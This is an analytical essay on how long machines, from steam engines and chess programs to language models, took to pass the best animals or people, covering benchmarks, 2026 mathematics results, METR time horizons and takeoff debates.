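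Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year as they improved from beginner level to Rybka, according to ratings that AI Impacts collected. Over the next 14 years they gained about 47 a year. So chess supports the view that the human level is no barrier, but programs passed it at about the same rate as they had been improving for half a century.

At the time, it was not obvious that chess programs would surpass the best humans. Coding Horror's *Chess* quotes an analyst who saw the top grandmasters and computers in "dynamic balance" and was not convinced that the computers would pull ahead. There was some evidence for this view. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, five years after Deep Blue's victory, and did not lose to a later version until 2006. The best players and programs were thus roughly level for almost a decade.

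The measured gains from extra computing may now be shrinking. Grace's 2013 report found that doubling the number of processors added 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program. A more recent forum thread is titled *Top programs get today 3-5 elo from core doubling*. Near-perfect players mostly draw with each other, and an improvement that doesn't change results doesn't raise a program's Elo rating. Draughts has already reached that point. Once a program can't lose, it may only be able to improve by beating weaker players more reliably.

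Go programs pulled ahead much faster. In October 2017 DeepMind (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 19 months earlier by 100 games to 0. Against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May, it won 89 games out of 100. By the Elo formula, that result corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(89/11) ≈ 363 points.

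Grace uses this result to date the overtaking because a three-game match cannot show who is stronger overall. AlphaGo Zero was 363 points stronger than the May version, so it was at least Ke Jie's equal if the May version was no more than 363 points below him. A player that far below him would win 11% of their games, and would win all three games of a match about once in 750 matches. The May version won all three, so 2017 is a safe date.

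Thompson and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero at 5,135 and the best human, Shin Jinseo, at 3,800. This 1,335-point lead is about twice what chess programs had built up in 14 years. The lead is probably overstated, because ratings tend to inflate when related programs mostly play each other. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) gives an example from Stockfish, a leading chess program. One version was rated 631 points above another from eight years earlier in the developers' own tests, but only 379 points above it on a list that includes many other programs.

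The calculation for Ke Jie also assumes that one number describes a player's strength, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C. This has not always held for Go programs. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to beat KataGo in most of their games, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, studied its method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. This was in early 2023, six years after Go programs had passed the best human player by any rating. Pelrine slowly surrounded one of KataGo's groups with a large ring of stones while distracting it with moves elsewhere on the board. Most human players would have seen the danger, but KataGo did not respond until it was too late.

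### Broken rocket cars

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, disputes the reasoning behind the idea that AI will cross the human range quickly. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone building a car from scratch might conclude that once it matches the slowest car in the yard, it will soon match the fastest. But the slow cars are slow because a part, such as the fuel tank, is broken. Repairing one might take an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast car. The same improvement could take two centuries for the home-made car, which has none of that design work.

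People may vary for a similar reason. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only slowly. In the textbook model, a mutation appears in a fraction *u* of gene copies each generation, and each carrier has a fraction *s* fewer children on average. Its frequency settles near

u / s

because at that point new copies appear as fast as selection removes old ones. If *u* is 1 in 100,000 and *s* is 1%, about one gene copy in 1,000 carries the mutation. Many genes affect the brain, so people differ in how many such faults they have and how serious these are. Neither *u* nor *s* depends on how hard it would be for an engineer to design a better brain. We would therefore see a wide range of human ability whether that task was easy or nearly impossible, and the range tells us little about which it is.

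Grace's most extreme example is a dead person, whose brain can be almost identical to a living person's. Computers surpassed the dead person's level long ago, but they did not then quickly surpass living people.

She allows that human variation would still be informative if the harm a typical mutation does were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement. Her argument removes one reason to expect a fast crossing of the human range, but it doesn't predict a slow one. The evidence that crossings have been slow has to come from cases such as the games.

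### Why the human range might take so long to cross

Alexander accepted AI Impacts' evidence but still found Yudkowsky's picture hard to give up, so he looked for ways to reconcile the two. He first considered Grace's point about mutations. He thought mutations explain why people differ, but not why AI should take so long to cross the range of human ability when the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably larger than the gaps between people.

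His next idea was that brains are built for things other than chess. He compared a chess player to a child whose gaming computer has been locked so that it only runs Minecraft, a game of building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks in the game, and it does a couple of operations a second on a machine capable of billions. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way. Good players would be those who can use more of the brain's real power, and the range of human skill would be wide because most people use so little of it.

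If this idea is right, the human range should be wide for skills that evolution did not prepare us for and narrow for those it did. Some of the evidence fits. Humanoid robots took about fifty years to run a half marathon as fast as an untrained jogger, then about one more year to beat the human record. AI Impacts estimates that image classifiers took three years to cross the human range. People evolved to run and to recognise objects, and in those two cases progress looked much as it does in Yudkowsky's drawing. In chess and StarCraft, which people did not evolve to play, programs started at beginner's level and then needed decades to cross the human range.

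Alexander rejected the idea because of driving, which relies on seeing objects and steering around them, as our ancestors did. In 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. Two cases that fit the idea and one that doesn't are not much evidence. In his essay, Yudkowsky describes human brains as adapted to hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and finds it amazing that Einstein managed to do physics with one. If the idea is right, physics would then be more like chess than like running, and AI might take a long time to go from a poor physicist to a great one.

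Alexander also considered whether programs are ever at a human level. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person and never gets lost, but it may handle ice or a stray animal badly. Its average falls somewhere among human drivers, even though no single ability does. KataGo fits this description. Uneven abilities would also lengthen the time a program takes to cross the human range, since its overall results keep improving until it has caught up on the last skill that matters. Alexander was puzzled that the average should land inside the human range so often. One of his readers, alexsloat, gave a good answer: people only stage contests that both sides might win, so nobody holds a match between people and computers at adding up spreadsheets. This explains why the known cases are close contests, but not why programs in those cases remained in the human range for decades.

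Alexander's remaining suggestion was that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong, and that the human range is enormous even compared with the gap between people and animals. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI gains points steadily and takes five years to reach the chimpanzee, it gains 4 points a year and reaches the village idiot after 12.5 years and Einstein after 50. Crossing the human range therefore takes 37.5 years, which is close to the figure for draughts, but only because of the numbers Alexander happened to choose.

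The biological evidence for such a scale is thin. Alexander cites a measure of brain size relative to body size on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 against 2), and nobody knows which comparison is right for intelligence. He also found that brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. The spread among the men, 450, is a little smaller than the gap of 550 between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee brain. The men vary much more than Yudkowsky's drawing implies, but size is a poor guide to how well a brain works.

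Job performance also varies a great deal. A 1957 study cited by AI Impacts found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. By comparison, the fastest runners are only about four times as fast as mediocre ones over a mile.

If the human range really is that wide, AI improving at a steady pace would take a long time to cross it. But evolution produced the whole range in a short time, which suggests that intelligence becomes easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He admitted that chess programs have not followed this pattern.

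### Are board games a special case?

Most of the good evidence comes from board games, which have fixed rules and a clear winner. AI Impacts concedes that chess, Go, poker and backgammon are similar enough that they could all be exceptions, even though programs play them with different algorithms. The most serious worry is that programs improved slowly and steadily because computers did.

The worry is easy to understand from how chess programs work. They look ahead through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies with each turn. With ten possible moves a turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and six turns ahead means a million. According to estimates in Grace's 2013 report, a computer had to be about six times as fast to look one turn further, and each extra turn was worth about 200 Elo points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000.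 Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power chess programs used grew by 38% a year. At that rate it grows sixfold every

ln(6) / ln(1.38) ≈ 5.6 years

so hardware alone should have added 200/5.6, or about 36 points a year. The actual gain from 1957 to 2019 was 37.6.

Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that the first chess programs tried to imitate human thinking, and that Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s, was the first to show that hardware speed might work better. Hsu designed the chips for Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second.

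Thompson and colleagues report that differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in chess programs' ratings. That figure doesn't show how much of the progress hardware caused, because programming methods improved over the same decades, and ratings would correlate strongly with computing power even if better methods had produced half the gains. Grace also notes that the 200-point estimate declines for stronger programs, and that attributing all the gains of the 1980s to hardware would mean that a decade of programming work contributed nothing.

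Changing the hardware and the program separately is more informative. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021. A good desktop processor became about eight times as fast between those years, and giving the old version that much extra computing closed 30% to 50% of the gap. Better programming therefore accounted for 50% to 70% of the gain. An earlier experiment by the same writer, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), slowed a modern version of Stockfish until it played only as well as Kasparov. It was then running at the speed of an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. Desktop programs did not reach the best human level until 2005, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

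Supercomputers reached the speed of a 1994 desktop much earlier. The Cray-1 of 1976 could do well over 100 million operations a second, though it had far less memory than the experiment allowed. With today's methods, somebody might have built a world-class chess program twenty years before Deep Blue. Hardware therefore can't have been the only constraint, and AI Impacts estimates that it accounts for roughly half of the progress in both chess and Go. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explains only 49% of the variation in Go performance. Go programs improved sharply after 2006, when programmers adopted a search method that judges a position by playing out many games from it, and again when DeepMind added neural networks.

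Even so, a crossing time that depends partly on hardware will not apply to a field where computing power grows at a different rate. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess. The human range, from 800 to 2,882, therefore corresponds to about 8.6 tenfold increases. Chess programs' computing power grew tenfold about every seven years, so that relationship alone would give a crossing time of around 60 years. If computing power had grown tenfold every two years, the crossing time would have been about 17 years.

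General intelligence might also gain more from each doubling of hardware or brain size than chess programs gain from each doubling of hardware. In a rough calculation, Grace started from evidence that brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence and a standard deviation of about 10% of its average. Doubling brain size is then an increase of about seven standard deviations (on a logarithmic scale), which would go with an increase of about two standard deviations in intelligence. She put this at roughly 300 Elo points, compared with 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware. At 300 points per doubling, seven doublings would cover the whole human range in chess. Grace says that every step is shaky, and a correlation among people does not show what doubling the size of a brain would do.

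StarCraft and Jeopardy! both suggest that programs crossed the human range slowly, but they add little evidence because they have the least reliable dates of all the cases. They would otherwise be useful, since neither is a board game and success at them doesn't depend mainly on looking ahead through every possible move.

In January 2015, Grace argued that an AI made of many narrow skills would not improve suddenly overall if each skill crossed the human range slowly and at a different time. She added that it wasn't clear why a more general method should be faster. Less than three years later, DeepMind had built a more general method for games.

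That method was AlphaZero, which used a single algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that earlier champion programs were so closely tuned to one game that adapting them to another took a lot of human work. AlphaZero started with only the rules of each game and became superhuman within a day of playing against itself. Researchers had needed decades to find that algorithm, but they did not need decades more for each new game. But few kinds of work outside games have exact rules that let a program practise millions of times and learn immediately whether it has succeeded.

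## Test scores and research results since 2012

Few skills have a rating system like chess's, so researchers mostly compare AI with people by giving both the same test, called a benchmark. On several benchmarks, AI crossed the human range in one to three years. In mathematics, language models went from children's word problems to gold-medal-level scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in under five years, whereas programs needed decades to go from beginner to champion at chess, draughts and Go. But AI is still worse than people at some work that depends on judgement, so there is no single date on which it reached human level.

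### Who sets the human score

A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key. Its makers usually give the questions to some people and publish the average human score. What it means to beat that score depends on who those people were and how hard they tried.

In SQuAD, a reading test that Stanford researchers published in 2016, the answer to each question is a word or phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. The researchers paid online workers to answer at a suggested pace of five questions every two minutes. To get a human score, they marked one worker's answers against those of other workers and gave full credit only for the same words. Most of the answers that lost credit were right except for extra or missing words. Beating this score only meant matching the answer key more often than hurried workers did, but when programs from Microsoft and Alibaba did so in January 2018, some newspapers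 reported that AI now read better than people.

The human score that a machine has to match can improve when people work more carefully. In October 2016 Microsoft announced a program that got 5.9% of the words wrong when transcribing telephone calls, about the same as professional transcribers. IBM then hired its own transcribers, who worked more carefully and got 5.1% wrong. Microsoft matched them in August 2017, ten months after its first announcement.

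The human score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, came mostly from one person. In ImageNet's yearly contest, a program had five guesses to place each photograph in one of 1,000 categories, over a hundred of which were dog breeds. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, asked colleagues to try the task, and they got about 13% to 15% of the images wrong. He then practised on 500 images and got 5.1% of the next 1,500 wrong. Many of his mistakes involved breeds he could not tell apart or categories he had forgotten were on the list.

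AlexNet, the program that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, got about 15% of images wrong, and a Microsoft program got 4.94% wrong in February 2015. This roughly matches AI Impacts' finding that programs took three years to go from untrained to trained human level. But the trained human level is the score of one student after some practice, and the best person might have done better.

AI Impacts also studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Programs were at first only slightly worse than experts but took about ten years to match them. That is three times as long as programs took to go from untrained to trained human level on ImageNet, though the gap seems to be a much smaller part of the human range.

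### How quickly programs pass new tests

People often say that each new test lasts less time than the one before. The dates for some well-known tests partly support this.

| Test | Published | AI passes the human score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone speech) | 1992 | 2016 | 24 years |
| ImageNet contest (photographs) | 2010 | 2015 | 5 years |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2016 | 2018 | 19 months |
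| GLUE (language) | 2018 | 2019 | about 1 year |
| SuperGLUE (harder language) | 2019 | 2021 | 20 months |
| ARC (visual puzzles) | 2019 | 2024 | 5 years |
| MATH (school competitions) | 2021 | 2024 | 3.5 years |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2023 | 2024 | 10 months |

Programs reached the human score much sooner on all the later tests than on Switchboard, but the interval has not shrunk steadily. ARC, which François Chollet designed to defeat programs that rely on memorised examples, took them as long as ImageNet did. For ARC, the human score is the 85% that its prize contest set as a target. A short interval may mean only that programs were already fairly good when the test came out, as the Wrights' first aeroplane was.

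A test with two human scores is more useful because it gives a crossing time, the time machines took to get from the lower score to the higher. On 20 problems from the MATH test, a computer science student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Google's Minerva passed the student in June 2022 with 50%, and OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist in September 2024 with about 95%. The crossing time is therefore 27 months, although the medallist had only an hour for the 20 problems and might have done better with more time.

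GPQA has questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even with web access and more than half an hour per question, while experts got 65%. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 39%, and o1 beat the experts 18 months later.

Good human scores are becoming too expensive to collect. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that the GPQA benchmark cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

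Recent crossing times may also be short because of the skills the tests cover. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, so developers can train a model by rewarding it for correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in other kinds of work.

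### Mathematics from word problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has problems for every level of skill, from small children to the best researchers. In October 2021 OpenAI published a set of word problems for schoolchildren. A small group of 9- to 12-year-olds got 60% right, and OpenAI's best system got 55%. Google researchers reached 74% in March 2022. Yet AI was still unreliable at arithmetic. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the leading models because they couldn't consistently multiply numbers.

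In July 2024 two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, while students have nine hours for all six. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in ordinary language, kept to the students' time limit and each scored 35, the minimum for gold.

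In *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, from early 2026, Epoch AI's researchers and the mathematician Daniel Litt were still discussing whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions with a million-dollar reward. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described answers to problems posed by Paul Erdős as AI's greatest successes in mathematics.

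On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI says the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues add that 42% come with a complete computer-checked proof, and that OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days. Ninety of the results concern problems on a list of the 500 most important in mathematics. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. Only 21% are counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions.

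In one of the papers, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem from 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians already knew that the relevant zeros all have a coordinate, called the real part, between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that the real part is always 1/2. The model proved that it is never above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

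The positions of the zeros limit how far the number of primes below *x* can be from its predicted value. With no zeros above 7/8, the error is at most roughly

x^(7/8)

and the full hypothesis reduces this to roughly x^(1/2). For *x* = 10^24, the limit falls from about 10^21 to about 10^12. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis while working with the company's internal Claude models.

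The crossing time for mathematics therefore ends in November 2026 at the latest, but its start is debatable.

| Start | Date | Years to the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| STUDENT, a program for algebra word problems | 1964 | 62 |
| Language models pass 9- to 12-year-olds | March 2022 | 4.7 |
| Olympiad silver | July 2024 | 2.3 |
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | 1.3 |

STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, solved school algebra problems, but only if they were written in a narrow range of English sentences. Like Cugnot's steam wagon in the history of cars, it worked in a limited way, and the best later machines worked differently. We would hardly say a child had learned to solve algebra problems if she could solve only those in a few fixed wordings, so 4.7 years is the better estimate. But the longer figure is a reminder that language models could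 draw on decades of other people's work on computing and machine learning.

The last two rows cover only the upper part of the human range. AI took 1 to 2.5 years to go from the level of an excellent student to proving something that no mathematician had been able to prove for 167 years.

### What "far beyond" could mean in mathematics

We can compare how many problems people and machines solve in a year, even though we can't say that one proof is ten times as good as another. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months to December 2026. That is a rate of 64 a year, 16 times the previous full-year record of four. Fewer than 32 were solved from 1992 to 2025, an average of less than one a year, so the new rate is at least about 70 times the old average.

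By this measure, AI went from matching the whole profession's pace to ten times that pace within months. Cars took 98 years to go from matching the cheetah's speed to ten times that speed. But the count includes problems that people solved with a lot of help from AI. The pace also cannot last, because at 64 a year the remaining 68 problems would run out in about 13 months. This measure therefore has a ceiling, as a percentage score does.

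A company can also solve more problems by running thousands of copies of a model at once, much as a mine owner could increase total horsepower by harnessing more horses. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each OpenAI result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000 with failures included. Even the higher figure is much less than a mathematician's yearly salary, so AI's lead does not come only from spending more.

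Some mathematicians would measure understanding instead. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces theorems only as part of producing understanding. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doubts that any of the October results has a direct practical use yet, but expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways. Nobody has measured how much understanding AI produces in a year. If people have to read and absorb the proofs, their reading speed limits that amount.

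The October results also seem to come from a familiar kind of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer found that two of OpenAI's solutions used a favourite trick of his, on problems he thought could not be further apart. In this case at least, AI went beyond mathematicians by applying an existing method more widely than they had.

### METR's time horizons

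Most tests stop being useful once AI scores nearly 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to avoid this problem by measuring a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They first timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, the shortest taking about a second and the longest many hours. They then ran AI models on the same tasks, about eight times on each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, they fitted a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the time people need. The curve has the form

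P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 6.75 hours, and 20% of the time on tasks that take them 108 hours.

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. METR's earlier estimate, covering models since 2019, was a doubling every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* had already reported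 the faster pace after METR's update in January 2026, and included a forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it hadn't slowed by November 2026.

The estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too low. But the November figure of 27 hours is close to her forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

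*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the calculation treats human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if those times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon measured at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

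### Why 27 times the length is not 27 times the ability

A model with a 27-hour time horizon is not necessarily 27 times as capable as one with a one-hour horizon, even though the tasks are 27 times as long. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

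Other test scores have the same problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that such scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. A small rise in score might mean a large gain in ability, or almost none. If this is right, we can date when AI passes a person on a test, but we cannot calculate a tenfold time from the scores.

Time horizons do not give a crossing time either, because they measure tasks by how long skilled people take and include no score for the best person. METR has to compare models with people separately. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

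AI models do worse when a task has no clear answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at test design, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

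Ordinary work at AI companies is also harder for models than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, all for 80% success. The METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. That sounds enormous, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is only

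3.6 × log₂(33) ≈ 18 months

of progress. The more serious difficulty for anyone extrapolating METR's trend is Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. In that case the delay is getting longer, and nobody can read the date when AI will do a year of real work from METR's chart.

### Yudkowsky's revised estimate

In 2025, someone wrote on social media that recent years had shown Yudkowsky's drawing of the village idiot next to Einstein to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between them, partly out of "youthful idealism". He later confirmed that by distance he meant the time AI takes to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

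But he did not give up the whole idea. He pointed out that the crossing had taken at most about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He also thought that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He had also won a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had thought it less likely than he did that AI would win olympiad gold by the end of 2025.

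Five years is a small share of 75, and much smaller than the share in chess, where programs spent their entire history until 2006 within the human range. But five years is far longer than people once expected. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote of a rapid local rise in AI's ability over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The number of years matters more than the share for anyone who has to prepare, because an extra fifty years of primitive AI beforehand would not have given them more time.

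People who discussed his remark offered several explanations for the slow crossing. One was that language models learn by imitating what people write. The internet has plenty of text by ordinary people, so a model can reach roughly their level quickly, but much less text shows how the best people think. On this view, progress slows near the human level because the examples run out, so the slowdown isn't evidence of a wide gap between ordinary and brilliant minds. A related suggestion was that models make up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge.

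Others replied that they saw no slowdown, since METR's time horizons had kept growing at least as fast as before. The mathematical results of 2026 also count against a general slowdown at the top of the human range, but they fit a narrower version of the imitation argument. When a computer can check the answer, a model can learn from its own successful attempts without an expert to copy. A computer can't check test design or philosophical argument in this way, and in those areas models are still near or below the level of skilled people.

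Some commenters questioned whether language models are the right test. A future AI that learns and reasons more like people do might still cross the human range in days. The progress of current models can't rule this out, but it also can't be used as evidence for a fast crossing.

### A cow in January and a proof in February

In 2015 Scott Alexander gave an example of what he meant by a "hard takeoff". In it, a toy AI is as clever as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun to build a ring around the sun.

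AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, so we can compare Alexander's example with what happened. Nobody knows when AI became as intelligent as a cow, but it was well past a cow at mathematics by March 2022, when it beat schoolchildren at word problems. The proof came 56 months later, which was still 16 months after olympiad gold. Only the final step, the 45 days from OpenAI's partial result to Alpöge's proof, came close to the speed in Alexander's example.

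In Alexander's example, an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is generally capable enough to also begin engineering on the scale of the solar system, such as a ring around the sun. The more important difference is that no such engineering followed the proof in 2026, when the best public models were still worse than people at some tasks that depend on judgement.

### Dating human level when abilities are uneven

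This unevenness makes it hard to say when a takeoff starts. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single subject. They see no natural way to choose tasks, weight them and add up the results.

Suppose an AI scores 300, 60 and 30 on three skills, and a typical person scores 100 on each. The AI's ordinary average is 130, above human level. Its geometric average, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is about 81, below human level. Someone who requires human level at every skill would judge the AI by its lowest score, 30. All three methods are reasonable, and if the skills improve at different rates, they could give dates for reaching human level that are many years apart.

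Machines passed people at addition in 1944, at chess in 2006 and at sorting photographs in 2015, but they have not yet passed skilled people at several kinds of judgement. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a good score on one is evidence about the rest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that this inference does not carry over to AI. Language models already beat the average person on IQ tests but cannot do everything an average person can. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that a silly mistake few people would make does not prove that an AI lacks great ability elsewhere.

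It is easy to measure how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it at a single skill, if there is a good measure of that skill. This is harder for AI as a whole, because AI can far surpass humans at some skills before it matches them at others. By December 2026, famous mathematical problems were being solved more than ten times as fast as mathematicians had ever solved them, while public models had still not reached human level at scoring philosophical arguments.

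## What a small collection of intervals can show

Across the 15 finished cases collected so far, machines took a median of 46 years to overtake the best animal or person. Other reasonable starting dates and benchmarks give medians from 11 to 64 years. Larger samples of technologies show how often progress jumps and how steady it otherwise is. We can infer little from any of this about how long AI will take to go from human level to far beyond it, because most of the evidence concerns a different interval.

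### The finished cases

The table uses the starting dates and benchmarks preferred in earlier sections. Overtaking times are in whole years. A dash means the measure has no human beginner's level or no meaningful ratios.

| Machine, measure and benchmark | First machine | Overtakes | Overtaking time | Crossing time | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes, level speed, swift | 1903 | 1911 | 7 | – | 36.5 |
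| Cars, top speed, cheetah | 1886 | 1899 | 13 | – | 98 |
| Steam engines, total power, draft animal | 1698 | 1712 | 14 | – | at most 60 |
| Image classifiers, ImageNet, trained person | 1998 | 2015 | 17 | 3 | – |
| Aeroplanes, altitude, vulture | 1903 | 1927 | 24 | – | over 99 |
| Aeroplanes, non-stop distance, godwit | 1903 | 1946 | 43 | – | over 80 |
| Draughts programs, best player | 1951 | 1994 | 43 | 38 | – |
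| Trains, top speed, cheetah | 1804 | 1850 | 46 | – | over 175 |
| Chess programs, best player | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | 49 | – |
| Go programs, best player | 1968 | 2017 | 49 | over 30 | – |
| Humanoid robots, half marathon, human record | 1973 | 2026 | 53 | 1 | not reached |
| Mathematics programs, best mathematicians | 1964 | 2026 | 62 | 5 | – |
| Supercomputers, operations per second, brain at 10^15 | 1945 | 2008 | 63 | – | 3 |
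| Engines, power per kilogram, steady muscle | 1712 | 1829 | at most 117 | – | at most 73 |
| Calculating machines, addition, abacus champion | 1642 | 1944 | 302 | – | under 2 |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) starts the interval for image classifiers with LeNet, a neural network from 1998. Earlier programs probably existed, so the interval of 17 years is a minimum.

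### How far the median moves

The median depends most on which machine counts as the first. An inclusive historian might start the intervals for cars and trains with Cugnot's steam wagon, for powered flight with Stringfellow's model of 1848, and for reaching the vulture's height with the first balloon. If Turing's chess program, Savery's pump and Schickard's calculator also counted, the median would rise to 63 years. A strict historian might accept only machines similar to the ones that eventually surpassed animals or humans: Newcomen's engine, Stephenson's Rocket, ENIAC, Sony's running robot, the ImageNet contest of 2010 and the language models of 2021. The median would then fall to 22 years.

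Easier benchmarks would compare trains with racehorses, calculators with a clerk, chess programs with a master and robots with an untrained jogger. With these and similar changes to the other rows, the median falls to 30 years. Harder benchmarks, such as a cheetah's burst of power or a brain that performs 10^17 operations a second, raise it only to 49 years.

| Choices | Median overtaking time |
|---|---|
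| As in the table of cases | 46 years |
| Earliest reasonable first machines | 63 years |
| Latest reasonable first machines | 22 years |
| Quickest measure for each kind of machine | 48 years |
| Slowest finished measure for each kind of machine | 49 years |
| Easier benchmarks | 30 years |
| Harder benchmarks | 49 years |
| Latest first machines and easier benchmarks | 11 years |
| Earliest first machines and harder benchmarks | 64 years |

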